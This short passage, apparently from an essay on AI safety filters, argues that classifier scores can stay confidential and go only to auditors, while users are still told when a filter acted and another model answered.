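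The risk of disclosing scores is a good reason to keep them from the public, but a much weaker reason to hide that a filter acted. An honest user needs to know when another model has answered, but can do little with a score of 0.62. An auditor judging whether the threshold is reasonable needs the scores and can receive them confidentially.
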